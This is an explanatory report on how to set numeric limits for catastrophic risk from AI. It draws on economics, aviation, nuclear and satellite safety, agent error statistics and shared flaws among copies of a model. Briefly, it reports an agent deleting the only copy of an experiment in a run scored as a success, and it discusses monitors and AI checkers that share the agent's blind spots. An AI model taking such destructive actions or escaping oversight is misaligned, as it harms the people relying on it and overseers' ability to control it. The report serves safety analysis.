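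At a risk of 1% a year, society should start using AI, then stop once *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount of wellbeing whether they are poor or rich. When γ is 2 or more, extra money soon adds very little, and wellbeing has a ceiling.

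With γ at 1, *v* rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, with a total risk of 2%.

Jones also worked out the largest one-time risk worth taking for a permanent change. For the last column of the table, he assumed that AI also halves death rates, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

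| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because wealth can raise wellbeing only so far. A longer life justifies a much larger risk, because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. A person who risks dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance at another century of life is risking years of life to gain more of them.

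These percentages are break-even points, not targets, because at those levels of risk using AI is no better than never using it. If a developer could cut a 4% risk to 1% by waiting a few years, the wait would usually be worth it. Jones acknowledged that delay may be the best choice while safety research is still reducing the risk. He also said his yearly risks of 1% and 2% were made up for illustration.

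### Consent and future people

Jones's calculation adds up everyone's welfare but leaves out whether the people at risk agree to it. Astronauts accept NASA's odds for themselves, but nobody has asked the public whether it accepts the risk from AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Russell made this complaint in New Delhi in February 2026, when he compared the AI race to Russian roulette.

Consent would be hard to get because people have different interests. In Jones's model, poor people should be willing to accept more risk, since extra consumption is worth more to them, while rich people have a lot to lose. So a single limit for the whole world would be too strict for some people and too loose for others.

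The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones noted that many people reject this, and that doing so could lead to lower limits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), another economic study of AI risk, notes that its own model makes a related assumption, that how a typical person trades consumption now against consumption later also determines how much existential risk humanity should accept.

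Giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the largest acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. If AI brings unlimited wealth but no medical progress, the acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3, and it approaches zero as the weight grows. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. But that result assumes death rates would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve them in a century or two, the gamble looks much worse.

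### Settling for what a government could achieve

The loosest proposal is in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It suggests a legal limit of, for example, 1% existential risk per company per month. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk, and regulators would use a weighted average of the estimates.

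The group based its 1% limit on how far the United States could lower the risk on its own while staying ahead of China, and did not argue that 1% is acceptable. In its example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might reduce this to about 40%, which is close to the 42% total risk from three companies each running a 1% risk every month for 18 months. The group itself called the limit "enormously high" compared with aviation's one in a billion per flight hour.

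In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tested whether a government could enforce a similar monthly limit without delaying any stage of AI development by more than a year. Gan used the forecasters' judgements of the danger and the pace of development. By those judgements, safety research would have to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. If the research is less than 57% as productive as the judgements imply, no policy can meet both the limit and the deadline.

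Gan also designed a policy in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes its original development schedule, with every step delayed. At the lowest research productivity at which this policy works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. An 8% risk is still higher than Jones's break-even points for γ of 2 or 3, unless AI also greatly extends life.

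| Proposal | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery practice | 1 in 10,000 a year, for one death | What industry accepts |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year | A stricter version of a meltdown limit, and natural risks |
| Compton | 3 in a million, once | Personal judgement |
| Jones, γ of 2 or 3, 10% growth | 1.9% to 4.9%, once | Break-even with the benefits of growth |
| AI Futures Project | 1% per company per month | What the US might achieve alone |

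### What governance researchers recommend

Researchers on AI governance have mostly discussed how to set and use a numeric limit on risk rather than proposing one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguished risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that should trigger extra safeguards. They advised companies to choose a risk threshold, use it to work out which capabilities are too dangerous, and then base most decisions on capabilities.

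Their reason was that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A strict limit on estimated risk also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) makes a similar point for the industry, that capabilities are easier to measure than risk but less informative about it. Koessler and colleagues wrote that to set the level of tolerable risk, somebody has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

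*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies state their risk tolerance more explicitly, eventually as probability times severity per unit of time, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. Until that is practical, a company can describe a scenario in words and attach a probability. The paper's example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This figure illustrates the format and would be startling as an actual tolerance. Under the framework, a company whose tolerance differs significantly from norms in other industries must justify the difference, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

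Two years after Koessler's paper, the problem was still unsolved. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed each stage of risk management and listed open problems, including some in setting risk criteria and deciding which risks to accept. They found no stable scientific consensus and noted that most standards for AI risk predate today's general-purpose systems.

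### What developers have committed to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). One criterion was a fully quantitative risk tolerance, with both a probability and a severity. No company had one. Meta, OpenAI and Magic received 10% as partial credit, Meta for hoping to quantify risks in future, and OpenAI and Magic for defining severe harm partly in numbers.

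The scores below also give credit for tolerances in words and for explaining how the company chose them.

| Company | Risk tolerance score | What the policy states |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | Catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each area of risk |
| OpenAI | 16% | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI | 13% | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse; nothing for loss of control |
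| Google DeepMind | Below 10% | "Heightened risk of severe harm", without a definition |
| Magic | Below 10% | Severe harm defined partly in numbers |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA | Below 10% | No tolerance combining probability and severity |

OpenAI has defined how many deaths would count as severe but has not said whether it would accept a 1% or a 0.0001% chance of causing them. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk of misaligned AI, saying its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory.

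Stelling and colleagues scored published documents, so a company may have an unpublished number. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, and explained its reasons at length.

### Marginal risk

Several developers judge a model by its *marginal risk*, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision let the company consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to release a model. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then be adding little risk. It would then also acknowledge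 the overall danger and press the US government to act.

A reasonable argument for this is that if a rival will release a dangerous model anyway, a company that holds back loses customers and makes the world only slightly safer. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

But the total risk can rise even when every company follows the rule. Suppose a company may release any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe, compared with the models already available. If ten companies each release a model that adds the maximum, the yearly chance rises by one percentage point. The next ten models are then compared with that higher level, so they can add another point.

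Judging models by their marginal risk can also keep an existing danger in place. Suppose two companies offer models that could help an amateur make a deadly virus, and either model alone would create a 1% yearly risk. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would achieve little while the other remains on sale, so neither company withdraws its model. A regulator could avoid both problems by setting a risk budget for the whole industry.

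### Who should set the limit, and what the law says

Koessler and colleagues considered regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, and Campos and colleagues wanted regulators to set them through democratic processes. But experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which had 166 participants, generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

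Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, argued that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They cited Starr's view that in a democracy a technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk. They also regard existential risk from AI as speculative and think talk of it has helped weaken ordinary safety standards. They would therefore probably object to most of the numbers above as well as to the people proposing them.

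A national regulator would solve only part of this problem. The AI Futures Project's limit reflects what the United States could achieve while competing with China, but people in Brazil or Nigeria, who have no vote in the United States or China, would face the same risk of extinction.

The main laws that refer to developers' safety policies contain several numbers, but no maximum probability of catastrophe. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The Act's code of practice requires signatories to submit a safety policy but lets them decide which risks are acceptable. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk partly by size, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own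 published policy, so it can fine a developer for exceeding a maximum probability only if the developer's policy states one.

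## Choosing the unit: per action, per deployment or over a lifetime

The limits proposed for AI use different units. Russell's is per year, Compton's is for a single event, and the AI Futures Project's is per company per month. The choice of unit can make the same limit look strict or lax. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a collection of safety standards from many industries, lists a target failure probability for American highway bridges of about 1 in 4,300 over a 75-year service life. The same target expressed per year is about 1 in 320,000, which sounds much safer.

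### What each unit hides

An *action* is a single step by an AI system, such as running a command or sending a payment. Developers can count failures per action from their logs, but an action has no natural boundaries. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something once in 10,000 commands and reads nine files for every command. If the developer starts logging each file read as an action, the failure rate falls to 1 in 100,000, though the agent behaves as before. A regulator could count only *consequential* actions, such as moving money, deleting data or changing who has access to a system. Even then, one script that deletes a thousand files may appear in the log as one action, and some harm comes from a series of steps that each look harmless.

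An *hour of running* is harder to redefine, but a faster system does more in that time. If new chips make an agent ten times faster and its error rate per action stays the same, its failures per hour rise tenfold, even though it is no more likely to fail at any given job. Conversely, an agent that spends 90% of its day waiting for replies looks ten times safer per hour than the same agent kept busy.

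A *task* is closest to what a customer pays for, but it can last two minutes or two weeks. As models improve, people give them longer tasks, so a steady failure rate per task can hide progress. Harm can also appear after the task is over. If an agent leaves a password exposed and a thief uses it months later, the developer may already have recorded the task as a success.

A *deployed model* is one version of a system, including all its copies, from release to withdrawal. This unit is convenient for a regulator that approves models one at a time, but a limit per model ignores how many models follow. Satellite regulation already has this problem. Under an American guideline from 2001, an object falling back from orbit should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone on the ground. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations*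 (2023) notes that the Federal Communications Commission judges this risk one spacecraft at a time, which leaves out the cumulative risk. It estimates that falling debris could injure or kill 0.6 people a year by 2035 if companies launch all the large constellations they had proposed and pieces of SpaceX's Starlink satellites reach the ground. Six thousand satellites falling each year, each exactly at the limit, would produce the same expected number of casualties. SpaceX says its satellites burn up completely, in which case the risk would increase only slightly.

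Pardini and Anselmo (2026) put the total chance of a casualty on the ground in 2024 at 5% to 10%, three to four times the 2019 level, after a sevenfold rise in uncontrolled re-entries. A Canadian team has recommended that regulators assess whole satellite constellations, according to the space journalist Leonard David.

A limit per *calendar year* covers all copies together, so if the fleet doubles, each copy's failure rate must roughly halve to stay within the limit. But a yearly limit doesn't specify how many years the AI will be in use. A limit over the *whole period of use* leaves the least unspecified, but somebody has to decide when the period ends, and nobody can count the total failures until then.

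### Ten million copies for ten years

Suppose 10 million copies of an AI system run day and night for ten years, and each takes 1,000 consequential actions a day. Ignoring leap days, that comes to

10⁷ copies × 1,000 actions × 3,650 days = 3.65 × 10¹³ actions

10⁷ copies × 24 hours × 3,650 days = 8.76 × 10¹¹ hours

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour would allow the AI fleet about 876 catastrophes over this period. The limit works for airliners because they operate for far fewer hours. The 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example fly 90 million hours in 30 years, about a ten-thousandth of the AI fleet's total.

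Now suppose society will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of even one catastrophe in the ten years. If each unit of exposure carries a probability *p* and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *N* units is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When the result is small, it is almost exactly *N* × *p*, so the limit for each unit is the budget divided by the number of units. The table assumes that a task takes 100 actions and that a new model replaces the old one every six months.

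| Unit | Number in ten years | Limit for each |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 3.65 × 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Hour of running | 8.76 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Task | 3.65 × 10¹¹ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Deployed model | 20 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Calendar year | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Whole period | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Every row is the same requirement in a different unit, but a politician might find 1 in 10,000 a year rather lax, while an engineer would find one failure in 37 quadrillion actions absurd. The limits per action, hour and task are only a starting point, because copies of one model share flaws and can fail together.

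### Flights, reactors and demands

Other industries have had to choose between units too. The FAA normally measures exposure in flight hours, but if a failure depends on the number of flights, it tells manufacturers to count flights instead. Landing gear, for example, is under the most strain at take-off and landing, however long the flight.

For nuclear power, the difficulty is choosing whether to count by reactor, by site or by country. The NRC has usually applied its safety goals to each reactor. *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (Fleming, 2011) argues that the health goals should cover the whole site, because the people nearby are exposed to every reactor on it. The NRC's advisory committee had already reached the same view, but its members could not agree on how to apply the core damage benchmark.

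The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, planned with two reactors, is one of the few for which analysts calculated the risk both per reactor and for the whole station. In 1983 they estimated the chance of core damage at 2.3 in 10,000 per year for each reactor and 4.3 in 10,000 per year for the station. The station's figure is slightly less than double because some accidents would damage both cores at once. The owners cancelled the second reactor, and later estimates for the first were much lower.

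The risk is higher across a whole country's reactors. A hundred reactors running for 20 years accumulate 2,000 reactor-years. If each reactor's risk is exactly the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one severe accident is about 18%. *Complacency on Nuclear Safety*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article written after the Chernobyl accident, put the chance of a core meltdown in the United States over 20 years at about 45%, which implies about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The NRC, replying to a May 1990 letter, urged considerable caution about averages drawn from the core-melt estimates it had submitted in 1985.

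Industrial safety engineers use one unit for equipment that rarely has to act and another for equipment that acts all the time. An emergency shut-off valve may sit unused for years. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a broken valve does no harm until it is needed, so the relevant measure is the chance that it is broken at that moment. When a system operates constantly, a failure may be dangerous at once, so engineers measure how often it fails. The standard IEC 61508 sets the boundary between the two categories at one demand a year. Its strictest level allows a chance of failure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per demand, or between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million per hour.

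The two scales roughly agree at the dividing line of one demand a year, where 1 failure in 10,000 demands means one in 10,000 years, or about 1.1 in 100 million hours. If demands came every hour, the same rate would mean a failure about every 14 months.

For software, the conversion can break down altogether. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that the standard's figure per demand is really the average share of time a system is unavailable. A program with zero unavailability can still give a wrong answer to one request in a thousand. Most AI failures are probably wrong answers from a running system, so a developer who reported only downtime would miss them.

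### The averaging dispute of 2024

Even "per flight hour" is ambiguous. Under the FAA's 2024 circular, engineers average a failure's probability over many flights, then divide by the length of a typical flight.

MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, written by a co-author of the latest industry standard on safety assessment, argues that the averaging step no longer makes sense. The FAA rewrote that step after public comment on the draft. For a hidden failure, the formula now divides the probability for a single unspecified flight by the total number of flights.

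Suppose a hidden fault has a one in a million chance of arising on each flight, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 flights. By the last flight before a check, the chance that the fault is present is about 1 in 1,000, and the average over all 1,000 flights is about 1 in 2,000. If an engineer applies the new formula to the last flight, the result is one in a million. That is the chance that the fault arises on that flight, and it is 500 times lower than the average chance that the fault is present.

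MathPages shows why the difference matters with the example of a fault that leaves an aircraft one failure away from a crash and arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics find it after ten flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights in that condition. If they find it after 10,000, the fleet makes 70,000. The fault arises equally often in both cases, but the danger is 1,000 times greater in the second. The circular separately limits the chance that such a fault is present, so the worst combinations have another safeguard, but less severe hidden failures still depend on the disputed formula.

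The same ambiguity would affect AI safeguards. If the monitor watching a fleet of agents breaks once a year, its failure rate is the same whether engineers notice within an hour or after six months. A target for a safeguard therefore needs to limit both the number of breakdowns and the hours agents run without it.

MathPages also objects to the FAA's rule for brief dangers, such as a fault that matters only during landing. Suppose such a fault has a 5 in a billion chance of causing a crash on each ten-hour flight. The FAA treats this as 5 in a billion per hour, which is over the limit. MathPages would divide by ten hours and get 0.5 in a billion, which is under the limit. It argues that dividing by flight length makes short-haul and long-haul aircraft equally safe per passenger mile. The disagreement is mainly about whether aircraft should be equally safe per journey or per mile. AI regulators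 would similarly have to choose whether systems should be equally safe per task or per hour of work.

### Why a constant yearly limit is not enough

Let *hₜ* be the hazard rate for catastrophe in year *t*. The probability of getting through *T* years is

S(T) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

As *T* grows, this stays above some positive number only if the hazards have a finite sum. The proof has two parts.

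1. Suppose the sum is infinite. Since 1 − h is never more than e⁻ʰ, S(T) is never more than e raised to the power −(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T). As the sum grows without limit, this falls to zero.
2. Suppose the sum is finite. After some year *m*, all the remaining hazards together add up to less than ½. A product of terms (1 − h) is never less than 1 minus the sum of the hs, so the chance of getting through every year after *m* is more than ½. The chance of getting through the first *m* years is also above zero, unless a catastrophe is certain in one of them. Multiplying the two gives a positive number.

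A system whose yearly chance of failure stays at a constant limit will almost certainly fail eventually, because its yearly hazards have an infinite sum. In *Nuclear War*, Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette. A player using a revolver with 600 chambers expects to live 100 times as long as one using a revolver with six, but still dies if the game never stops. Hellman concluded that even halving the number of nuclear weapons would only postpone a war.

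Postponing a catastrophe can still be worth a lot. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 63%. At 1 in 10,000 a year, it is 1%, and the cumulative chance takes about 7,000 years to reach 50%. A constant limit at that level is reasonable for a few decades but a poor rule for a permanent technology.

A falling hazard does not guarantee a finite sum either. If the hazard is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum is infinite. But it grows so slowly that the chance of catastrophe within a million years is only about 13%. For practical decisions, the total over a period people care about matters more than whether the sum converges.

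### A limit that falls every year

Political scientist Joseph Nye's 2022 article in The Strategist, *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the total chance over all time is about 5% (1% ÷ (1 − 0.8)).

Nye also criticised the comparison with games of chance, because what happens in one year changes the odds in the next. He thought the risk was lower in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so high in 1962. This is a good objection to assuming a constant hazard, but it doesn't affect the proof above. Each *hₜ* is the chance of catastrophe given what happened in earlier years, so the years don't have to be independent.

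Garwin's pattern fits a total AI budget of 1 in 1,000 for all time if it starts at 1 in 5,000 a year. The table is for a fleet that begins with 10 million copies and doubles every year, assuming that copies fail independently.

| Year | Limit for the whole fleet | Budget used so far | Copies | Limit per copy per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 20% | 10 million | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | 1 in 6,250 | 36% | 20 million | 8.0 × 10⁻¹² |
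| 5 | 1 in 12,200 | 67% | 160 million | 5.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10 | 1 in 37,300 | 89% | 5.1 billion | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fleet's risk has to fall by only 20% a year, but each copy's risk has to fall by 60% a year, or nearly 4,000-fold between the first year and the tenth. A single breakthrough in alignment would not be enough unless it removed almost all the risk. Developers would have to keep finding the causes of failures and near misses and removing them from later models, faster than new abilities created new causes. Governments could help by making the world harder to damage, for instance with better defences against engineered viruses, and by slowing the fleet's growth. If the fleet stayed at 10 million copies, each copy's risk would have to fall only about 7-fold over the same period.

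This schedule uses two-thirds of the budget in the first five years, when developers know least about their systems. That may be realistic, but it gives little protection if progress on safety stalls. A regulator could instead start with a lower limit and reduce it more slowly. If the limit is 1 in 20,000 in the first year and falls by 5% each year, the total is again 1 in 1,000, but the first five years use only 23% of it.

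### Dividing a total budget

Different decisions need different units. A government deciding how much risk to accept needs a total for all AI systems over a long period, and a yearly limit to check progress against. A regulator deciding whether to approve a release needs a limit for that model, based on a stated maximum level of use. If customers use the model twice as much as planned, the developer should need a new approval. Engineers comparing two versions of a model need failures per consequential action or per task, measured on the same work. They should measure an emergency shutdown system by its failures per demand, and a monitor that runs constantly by its hours out of service.

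These limits have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a government sets a ten-year budget of 1 in 1,000 for the fleet of 10 million copies. It allocates a fifth of the budget to each of four developers and keeps a fifth in reserve. Each developer runs a quarter of the copies and releases 20 models, one after another.

| Level | Limit |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, ten years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Each developer, ten years | 1 in 5,000 |
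| Each model, from release to withdrawal | 1 in 100,000 |
| Each of a model's 456 billion actions | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The last figure is too small for an engineer to work with, but most actions cannot cause a catastrophe. If developers restrict access so that only one action in a million could cause one, such as an order to a DNA synthesis company or a command to a power grid, each model takes about 456,000 dangerous actions. The limit per dangerous action is then about 2 errors in 100 billion. If an independent check also stops 999 in 1,000 dangerous errors, the model may make one such error in about 46 million dangerous actions. That is still very strict, but restricting access and adding the check loosened the limit a billionfold without changing the model.

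Equal shares are simple but can be unfair. NRC staff considered a similar scheme for plants made up of several small reactors, which would split the core damage goal for one large reactor among them. With eight reactors, each would have to meet a goal of 1 in 80,000 a year. Fleming noted that this ignores how much less harm an accident in a small core would do. Equal shares for AI developers would likewise treat a company with a narrow medical model the same as one whose agents run power stations. Shares based on use would avoid this but reward companies for growing quickly. A government also has to decide whether a fifth developer gets part of the reserve or part of the other four developers' shares.

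A year without a catastrophe still uses up part of the risk budget. After five such years, a developer might argue that it has used none of its budget and deserves a full new one for the next ten. If the government agrees each time, the budget becomes a constant yearly limit again, and the total risk can rise toward certainty.

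## Adding up failures across steps and copies of one model

The budgets in the previous section used the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ for the chance of at least one failure in *N* tries. If an agent averages one error per 1,000 steps, it has a 9.5% chance of making at least one in 100 steps, 63% in 1,000 steps and 99.3% in 5,000. To get through 1,000 steps without an error 99% of the time, it needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

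The formula comes from multiplying the chances of success, so it assumes that every try carries the same risk and that one failure makes no other failure more likely. Both assumptions are doubtful for an agent working through a long task, and the second is even more doubtful for thousands of copies of one model.

### Whether an AI agent has a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked at METR's tests of how long a task an AI agent can complete. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success is then

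S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is what one would expect if a long task is a chain of small ones and the agent has to get every one right.

Under this rule, an agent can reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long. Each further nine of reliability divides the length by ten. The best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes, which implies 80% success at 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15 minutes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard implies. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour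 tasks, where the rule predicts less than 1%.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here *s* sets the time scale, and *k* determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

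The difference is large at high reliability. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, it succeeds on 99% of tasks that take about nine minutes and 0.1% of tasks that take 100 hours. With *k* at 0.6, the task length for 99% success drops to half a minute, but success at 100 hours rises to 6%. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a task length 20 times longer at 99% success. Ord concluded that nobody knows which is right, so task lengths at 99% reliability are very uncertain. Failure targets for AI are often six nines or more, where the curves differ even further.

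### Why success curves cannot show the direction of the hazard

A hazard can appear to fall only because easy and hard tasks are mixed. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. A constant hazard that gave 72% at one hour would give less than 4% at ten, so the hazard seems to fall even though it is constant on each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

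Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the problem is general. If METR's curve declines gently enough, tasks with falling, constant or rising hazards could all have produced it, and more data of the same kind would not show which did.

Zhao solved this by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as a two-hour task once. If the hazard rises, an agent that reaches the second hour of the long task is more likely to fail in that hour than in the first hour of a new run, so it completes two one-hour runs more often than one two-hour run. If the hazard falls, it completes the two-hour run more often.

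In the older of METR's two data releases, all five of the most capable models showed signs of a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer release, three of the five models with enough data showed such signs. But when Zhao kept only the newer tasks that people had timed, excluding those with estimated times, none of the ten most capable models showed them. No model in either release clearly showed a falling hazard, though Zhao does not treat this as evidence that hazards never fall.

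The test also needs two assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. Long and short tasks must have the same mix of difficulty per minute, and a one-hour task must resemble the first hour of a two-hour task. The second assumption is probably often false, since a two-day project can be hard from the first minute. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that human time is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Researchers could settle the question by giving agents the same task at several lengths.

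### Errors that lead to more errors

Logs of agents' individual steps give more direct evidence. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. In programming and computer use, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Agents solved the task after a first mistake in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Programming agents tended to miss their mistakes but recover anyway, because the software they worked on gave them plenty of feedback. Agents operating a computer noticed their mistakes more often but failed to recover.

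Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but they never fully removed the error. The new plan often kept the false belief that had caused the problem. The sample contains only failures, so it provides little evidence about how often agents recover, and an AI model did the labelling.

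At the same average error rate, clustered errors affect fewer tasks than independent errors do, but each affected task tends to contain more of them. Suppose an agent averages one error per 100 steps. If the errors are independent, 63% of its 100-step tasks contain at least one. If errors come in bursts of ten, a burst starts only once per 1,000 steps on average, so about 10% of tasks contain any errors, but most of those contain many.

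*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), which covers 23,392 runs of ten open models, found that some models' success fell faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to clustered errors. That explanation is doubtful, because at a fixed average error rate, clustering should make success fall more slowly. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 76% of short tasks. If its errors were independent and long tasks offered four times as many chances to fail, it would have succeeded on 33% of long tasks, but it managed 22%. Long tasks may offer more than four times as many chances, since they would take a person at least six times as long. By the same calculation, DeepSeek V3 should have succeeded on 74% of long tasks, but it managed 85%. The weaker models may find each step of a long task harder.

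All these data concern task failure, which doesn't capture every harm. In Rahman and colleagues' data, one agent deleted the only copy of an experiment in a run that counted as a success. Nobody appears to have measured whether the chance of serious harm changes during a long run. Still, the clustering of failures is a good reason not to apply a harm rate from short tests to every step of a long task, because an agent that has already gone wrong may be much more dangerous per step than one that has just started.

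### How copies share flaws

Copies of a model share its flaws because they have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. They can therefore fail in the same way without coordinating, though they might also coordinate on purpose.

The repeated runs in METR's data are also evidence about copies, because running a model twice on one task is much like giving the task to two copies. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time. Copies can still differ, because a model's output is usually partly random and copies in use receive different requests.

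Engineers have long dealt with common-cause failures in hardware. A simple method uses the *beta factor*, written β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. If each of two pumps fails with probability *p*, then

chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. If they share no causes of failure, both fail together once in a million demands. If 10% of each pump's failures come from a shared cause (β = 10%), both fail together about once in 10,000 demands, which is 100 times as often. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding a third pump of the same kind would hardly help. Engineers often use values of β between 1% and 10% for hardware. For mistakes that copies of a model learned in training, β is probably much closer to 100%.

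This weakens the safeguard in the previous section's example, an independent check that stops 999 in 1,000 dangerous errors. Suppose the checker is another copy of the model and has the same blind spot that causes a tenth of the agent's errors. It then misses about 10% of errors instead of 0.1%, and the remaining risk is about 100 times higher than planned.

### Programs written by separate people

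One remedy is to use systems built by different people. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, three mediocre ones can be far more reliable together than any one alone.

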